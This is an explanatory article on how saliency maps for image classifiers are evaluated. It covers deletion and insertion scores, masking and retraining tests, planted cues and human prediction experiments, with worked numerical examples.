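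Researchers can also train networks to resemble people more closely. Fel and colleagues added a penalty for differences between a network's gradient map and the ClickMe map of the same picture, at several levels of blur. A vision transformer's agreement with the human maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the agreement between people, and its accuracy on ImageNet rose by 4%. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) reports that training a vision transformer on records of where people looked brought its saliency closer to human gaze. Training on the same amount of gaze data shuffled between pictures gave a poorer match, so the improvement depended on where people had looked in each picture.

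If a network was trained to produce human-like maps, those maps are weaker evidence that its features are human-like. Measures that the training didn't target are more informative. Linsley and colleagues report that networks trained on ClickMe maps also became better at predicting neural activity in monkeys and responded to adversarial changes more as people do, which suggests that the training changed more than the maps.

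If more accurate networks without such training do rely more on backgrounds and fine texture, people may find images harder to recognise when masked using a newer network's saliency maps than an older one's, even when the attribution method is equally accurate for both.

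## What further tests show whether the map captures what drives the decision?

A direct way to test a saliency map is to hide or reveal the regions it marks and record how the network's answer changes. *RISE* (2018), which introduced two widely used tests of this kind, argues that a score based on human judgement can't establish whether a map correctly shows what drives the network's decision.

### Deletion and insertion curves

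Both tests rank the pixels by their saliency scores. Deletion hides the highest-ranked pixels first and tracks the probability that the network gives to its original label. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred picture and uncovers the pixels in the same order. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, define the two scores as averages over N steps:

deletion = (1/N) Σ f(picture with the top k pixels hidden)

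insertion = (1/N) Σ f(picture with only the top k pixels visible)

Here f is the probability of the label, and k runs from 1 to N. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

Suppose the classifier that relies on ripples is given the picture of the boat on the lake, divided into four equal regions. With nothing visible, the classifier gives "boat" a probability of 0.1. Revealing the water adds 0.6, revealing the hull adds 0.2, and revealing the sky or shore adds nothing. One map ranks the regions water, hull, sky, shore, and another ranks them hull, sky, shore, water.

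| Map and test | After 1 region | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water first, deletion | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Water first, insertion | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Hull first, deletion | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Hull first, insertion | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The water-first map does better on both tests, although people would recognise the boat sooner through the hull-first map.

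The two tests can disagree when a picture contains the same evidence twice. Suppose the water lies in two strips, and the classifier gives "boat" 0.9 if either strip is visible and 0.1 if neither is. A map that ranks the left strip first and the right strip last gets a perfect insertion score of 0.9, because the left strip is sufficient. Its deletion score is a poor 0.7, because the classifier still gives "boat" 0.9 until the right strip is removed at the end. A map that ranks both strips first also scores 0.9 on insertion, but a better 0.3 on deletion.

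Some attribution methods therefore look for regions that do well on both tests. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, search for a set of regions X with a high value of

F(X) = G(X) + G(U) − G(U∖X),

where G is the network's response to the visible regions, U is the whole picture, and U∖X is everything except X. In the example, the left strip alone gives 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9, and both strips together give 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7.

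A map's form also affects its scores. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, because a spread-out map adds useful secondary evidence early on. The paper favors deletion because deletion starts from the real picture, while insertion starts from a black one unlike anything the network was trained on.

Neither score, as people usually compute it, involves any label except the one the network chose. Masks made to favour "frog" could turn a bird into a frog for the network, so a high insertion score for the chosen label isn't enough. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a check on the other labels. If f is the network's probability for a label on the whole picture and g is the insertion score of the map for that label, then, leaving aside small thresholds for very low probabilities,

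completeness = min(g/f, 1) and soundness = min(f/g, 1).

In one picture, the network gave "desk" a probability of 0.67. Three maps for that label had insertion scores of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.43. Completeness is the insertion score divided by that probability, capped at 1, so their completeness was 0.97, 1 and 0.64. The frog masks fail on soundness because a label scored high under them even though the network gave it a probability of almost zero on the whole picture.

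A network can also learn to produce maps that score well. Schinagl and colleagues trained one directly on the deletion and insertion scores, and had to vary the size of the regions during training to discourage pixel-level tricks that exploit those scores. A good deletion score is weaker evidence for a map from such a network than for one from a method that wasn't trained on the score.

### Masked pictures are unlike the training pictures

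If the boat score falls when a black patch covers the hull, the network may have lost its evidence for a boat, or it may be reacting to a patch unlike anything in its training images. Researchers call this mismatch between training and test images distribution shift. A map could get a good deletion score by marking the places where a black patch disturbs the network most.

A study of breast scans shows that image networks can fail badly on masked pictures. Gupta and colleagues say in a footnote that trained image networks generally still work on such pictures, which may be true for some networks and fillings.

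In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested maps of a transformer that classifies MRI scans of single breasts as no lesion, benign or malignant. They ran the deletion test on 116 scans with four ways of removing a patch. Three replaced the patch with a fixed value: an extreme black, an extreme white, or the darkest value in that scan. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from using the patch anywhere in its calculations, so the patch needs no filling. The table gives the average deletion scores, where lower is better.

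| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best map beat random removal by only 0.009, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, did slightly worse than random. The best maps beat random removal by 0.176 with attention masking, and HiResCAM also clearly beat it. The scores with black patches were all near 0.33, the probability that a network with no information would give each label. Apparently, a few black patches were enough to make the network's answer unreliable, wherever they were placed.

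Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the settings. The evidence for this is weaker for the two leading methods, which swap places from one filling to the next, because their scores differ by at most 0.01 and their confidence intervals overlap. The results show more clearly that a filling can hide the difference between a useful map and a random one.

Whether a map is specific to a label also mattered. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all three labels, the deletion score with attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which removed about four fifths of the method's lead over random removal. The averaged maps also treated negative evidence differently, so the loss of information about the label may not account for the whole change. Still, the result is a reason for caution when comparing maps that depend on the label with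 maps that hardly do, such as those from guided backpropagation.

Attention masking is probably the cleanest remedy for distribution shift, but it works only for transformers, not for networks such as AlexNet. For other networks, researchers can fill the hidden area with something less unusual than black, such as the averages of neighbouring pixels used in ROAD. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) uses photorealistic fillings. When the researchers expanded each mask by 3 pixels, its method did better than two versions of LIME on most summary statistics for 100 ImageNet pictures. LIME is an older method that hides segments of a picture to find out which ones matter.

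Filling the removed region with realistic content can make a correct map look wrong. If the region contained a boat on a lake, an inpainting program may paint another boat there. The network's score then stays high, as if the map had marked something unimportant.

*Inpainting Insights* scored its maps by cropping, which needs no filling. The experimenter finds the smallest rectangle that contains the most salient regions, enlarges that crop, and gives it to the network. Gupta and colleagues state the score as

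s = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p),

where a is the rectangle's share of the picture and p is the network's probability for the label on the crop. Lower is better. A rectangle covering a quarter of the picture with p = 0.8 scores −1.39 + 0.22 = −1.16 in natural logarithms. The crop looks like an ordinary photograph, but it tests only sufficiency, and two strips of water on opposite sides of a boat force the rectangle to include the boat.

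### Removing pixels and retraining the network

Another way to address distribution shift is to include masked pictures in the training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this procedure as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain".

1. Compute a saliency map for every picture in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of pixels, say 30%, with a fixed value in all of them.
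3. Train a new network on the altered pictures and measure its accuracy on the altered test set. Repeat the training five times, because the result varies by chance.
4. Do the same for other shares and other attribution methods, and compare the results with random removal.

If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels contained information that the new network couldn't replace. The benchmark also includes a check on artificial data, with the informative inputs removed last. Accuracy after retraining stayed level, as it should, until 75% of the inputs had been removed and only informative ones were left to remove.

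According to Poolpol and colleagues, the benchmark showed that several familiar methods did about as well as random rankings. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and found that removing the pixels guided backpropagation ranked highest didn't lower accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM did much better. The order was reversed in the 2021 recognition experiment, where people did best with guided backpropagation.

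Smoothness may explain part of Grad-CAM's lead. In the same paper, smoothing another method's maps raised its ROAR results to Grad-CAM's level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD. If single pixels are removed along the edges of a boat, their neighbours still reveal the edges, whereas removing a solid patch hides a whole part of the boat. The blur that Langlois and colleagues applied to their maps might therefore have changed guided backpropagation's ROAR results too.

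A bigger difficulty is that ROAR tests a new network. If the water is blacked out in every training picture, a network retrained to replace the classifier that relies on ripples can learn to recognise hulls instead. Its accuracy then hardly falls, and the map scores badly even though it correctly showed what the old network used. The benchmark paper acknowledges that accuracy may stay level until every copy of a redundant cue is removed. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) lists the same weakness for correlated features. Together with the leak through the shape of the mask, this makes ROAR a better measure of where a dataset holds information about the labels than of how one trained network uses that information.

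### Networks with a planted cue

All these tests would be easier to interpret if researchers knew beforehand what the network relied on. They can arrange this by planting a cue, such as a small anchor printed in the corner of every boat photograph in the training set. The network may not learn to use the anchor, so they would check by adding it to pictures of dogs and removing it from pictures of boats. If the network labels the dogs as boats and stops labeling the boats as boats, a faithful map must mark the corner when the anchor is present.

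*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) used networks of this kind to test what people learn from saliency maps. The researchers varied the amount of noise in the training data, so they knew roughly which of two cues mattered more to each network. Fifty online workers looked at pictures with their saliency maps and judged which cue was more important to the network. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The maps may still be faithful, because a correct map can mark both cues without making it clear which one matters more.

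A less demanding method works with ordinary networks. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) builds on a test by Arias-Duart and others (2022), who joined four photographs of various classes into a mosaic. A map for "boat" should put most of its positive scores on the boat photographs. If 60 of its 80 units of positive score fall there, it scores 0.75. The test assumes that the evidence for "boat" lies mostly in the boat photographs. This is plausible but not certain, since a photograph of a harbour wall may also contain ripples that count towards "boat". The test would expose a map that doesn't depend on the label, because that map would be the same for every class in the mosaic.

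Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, replaced photographs with simple logical problems built from AND and OR, so they knew which inputs mattered in every case. They included inputs that never mattered as a baseline. No method they analysed captured all the necessary information in every scenario, and in their earlier work many methods gave irrelevant inputs scores above zero.

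In the OR problems, either of two inputs is enough for the answer, as with the two strips of water. A map that gives each input a single score can't show this, so even a perfect method can't always produce one right map.

### Do automated scores agree with people?

If automated scores predicted how well people do with a map, researchers could skip human experiments. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compares automated scores with human performance for Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME, using a ResNet50 and 12 ImageNet categories. Each of 166 participants saw maps from only one method. In each trial, they saw three pictures from one category with their maps, estimated how often the network classified that category correctly, and judged which of six further pictures it would get right.

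| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements about single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |

People estimated the network's accuracy best with Grad-CAM, while guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven automated measures. Trust and satisfaction didn't differ between the groups. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that guided backpropagation would help people most.

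The automatic scores disagree with each other as well as with people. Deletion and insertion are both meant to measure faithfulness, yet deletion favoured guided backpropagation and insertion favoured Grad-CAM. This would be expected if sharp maps score better on deletion and spread-out maps score better on insertion. The results also depend on which scores are chosen. Kares and colleagues note that earlier comparisons, including one by Zhang, Torres Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, had found Grad-CAM fairly strong on most scores.

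The differences in human performance are small, and the experiment had no group without maps, so it can't show that any of the three methods helped. A ResNet50 classifies roughly three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly. If the test pictures were typical, someone who always answered "correct" would have made fewer errors than the participants did.

Kares and colleagues also checked whether people's estimates were more accurate for categories whose maps had better automated scores. Better deletion scores went with more accurate estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME, but better insertion scores went with less accurate estimates for LIME. Each relationship is based on 12 categories. The statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between categories, so its p-values probably make the relationships look more certain than they are.

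A related question is whether a network that predicts people's judgements also reveals what those judgements depend on. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, fitted six pretrained networks to ratings of how authentic 1,367 AI-generated pictures looked. Two of them, DenseNet161 and one trained with the Barlow Twins method, predicted the ratings about equally well (correlations of 0.63 and 0.62). The best networks reached about 80% of the highest correlation that the noise in the ratings allowed.

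The networks' maps agreed much less than their predictions. When the researchers retrained one network's added layers from new random starts, its Grad-CAM maps correlated at 0.78 to 0.99, but correlations between different networks were generally weak. For a method that covers small patches, they were close to zero, except for a correlation of 0.35 between two VGG networks. The VGG networks had also used quality as a shortcut for predicting authenticity. Pictures that people rated as authentic tended to get high quality ratings too, and once the researchers removed the influence of quality, the VGG predictions had almost no relation to authenticity.

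Agreement within each network is high partly because the design kept the pretrained layers fixed. The low agreement between networks may come from real differences in what they use or from errors in the maps. Either way, matching people's answers didn't determine what evidence those answers were based on.

### Predicting the network's answer

In forward simulation, people predict the network's output rather than identify what the picture shows, which is closer to the purpose of a saliency map. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used this task in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, with 1,150 participants in total.

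Each participant went through three training sessions. In each session, they studied five pictures with the network's answers and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new pictures without any maps. Hiding the maps at this stage matters, because a map could give away the answer without teaching anything about the network. The usefulness of a method is

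utility = accuracy after training with maps / accuracy after training without maps,

combined over the three sessions. One control group saw maps that marked whatever stood out in the picture, computed without the network.

The pictures came from three problems. In the first, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The network had misclassified half of the pictures, so a participant who just named the animal would score 50%. The second problem was to tell two plant families apart by their leaves, and the third was to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes, which the network often confused. An asterisk marks a significant improvement over training without maps.

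| Map shown during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Map made without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the husky problem, average accuracy was about 82% after training with Grad-CAM and 62% after training without maps. Participants had learned to look at the background and ignore the animal. A map that always uncovered the animal would have made the pictures easier to recognise, but it would also have made it harder to predict the network's decisions.

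Colin and colleagues say that the uninformative maps made people perform worse than having no maps, and *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of such experiments, repeats the claim. The averages support it for the animals but not for the leaves, where the control group scored 1.02.

None of the maps helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues found no sign, at least by the deletion score, that the maps were less faithful for these images. They suggest that the marked regions looked too similar in the two species for a map to help, since it shows where to look but not what to look for. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues likewise found that maps helped people notice some features a network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting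 its answers on new pictures.

Failure in a prediction task is therefore weak evidence against a map. Success at predicting the network's answer is more informative than success at naming the object, especially when the network is often wrong, because people can't rely on knowing what boats and dogs look like. Even so, the map may not be faithful in detail, since a rough blob over the snow may teach people the right rule even if the network used only one corner of that area. Across the three problems, methods with better deletion scores were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less useful.

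### A design that combines the tests

Each of these tests misses something that another can check, and one experiment could combine most of them. It would vary whether the map comes from the trained network or from one with random weights, whether the mask is correct or incorrect, and whether people or the trained network view the masked picture. The viewing network must always be the trained one, because a random network has no meaningful answers to preserve. Müller and colleagues had people and a network view the same segments, but did not make the other two comparisons.

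Each figure in the made-up results below is the share of trials in which the viewer gives the label that the trained network gave the whole picture.

| Viewer | Trained map, correct mask | Trained map, incorrect mask | Random map, correct mask | Random map, incorrect mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Trained network | 70% | 20% | 30% | 20% |

For people, the correct mask adds 30 points with the trained map and 25 with the random one, so only 5 points depend on training. For the network, it adds 50 and 10 points, so 40 depend on training. Testing the network would therefore show that the map contains information about what the network learned, which someone testing only people would largely miss.

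Pictures that the network mislabels are the most revealing, because a map that always marks the main object will look faithful when the network correctly labels a boat. Suppose instead that the network labels a boat with a tall striped sail "lighthouse". A faithful map for that label should mark whatever led to it, so the network should still produce "lighthouse" when given only the marked region. Hiding that region should lower the score for "lighthouse" and may make "boat" the top label.

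| Network's answer through the mask | People's answer | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | Lighthouse | The region contains misleading evidence that people can see too |
| Lighthouse | Boat | The region is sufficient for the network's mistake, but people use it differently |
| Lighthouse | No clear answer | The region is sufficient for the network but means little to people |
| Boat | Boat | The map has uncovered the object and missed the cause of the mistake |

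In the last row, the map would get the highest score on the usual recognition task. In the second and third rows, the network's output supports the map regardless of how people answer. Their answers add information about whether they could have spotted the cause themselves.

The wrong label must name something that isn't in the picture. If the network answers "lighthouse" for a picture of a boat, and a lighthouse stands on the shore behind it, the result is no more informative than a correct answer. Researchers should also compute a map for "boat" from the same picture. If both maps uncover the same region, or if either one can make the network give any label, the method fails the soundness check. Gu and colleagues already evaluate their search on both failure cases and correct answers.

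Distribution shift remains a problem when the network views the masked images. The incorrect masks help, because they use the same filling and reveal the same area, but the breast scans suggest that a bad filling can obscure the difference between masks. Repeating the network trials with several fillings takes only computing time. If the network still gives the wrong label with a blurred filling but not with a black one, the result depends on the filling as much as on the map.

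### How much should a pass change our minds?

The value of a test depends on how often bad maps pass it. Suppose we think a map is as likely to be faithful as not, and faithful maps pass a test 80% of the time. If unfaithful maps pass 70% of the time, then by Bayes' rule

P(faithful | pass) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.53.

A pass has barely changed our belief. If only 10% of unfaithful maps pass, the same calculation gives 0.89.

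| Unfaithful maps that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 53% | 40% |
| 40% | 67% | 25% |
| 10% | 89% | 18% |

These rates are illustrative, but the recognition task with correct and incorrect masks may well resemble the top row. An edge detector or a map that marks the middle of the picture could pass this task without a trained network, while a faithful map of ripples could fail it. The test on misclassified pictures should be nearer the bottom row, because a map that only marks the object is unlikely to preserve a wrong label.

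Repeating a weak test helps less than it seems. If maps that capture what drives the decision pass 80% of the time and other maps pass 70% of the time, five independent passes would raise belief that a map captures it from 50% to 66%. But the passes wouldn't be independent, because a method that redraws edges will do so on the next set of photographs too. A different kind of test, one that a map can't pass by showing only edges, would add more evidence.

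Researchers could train several networks that provably rely on a planted cue, such as an anchor in the corner of each boat image. They would then make some maps that mark the anchor and others that mark the boat, and measure what share of each kind passes the recognition task. The boat maps would probably pass more often than the anchor maps, which are the correct ones.
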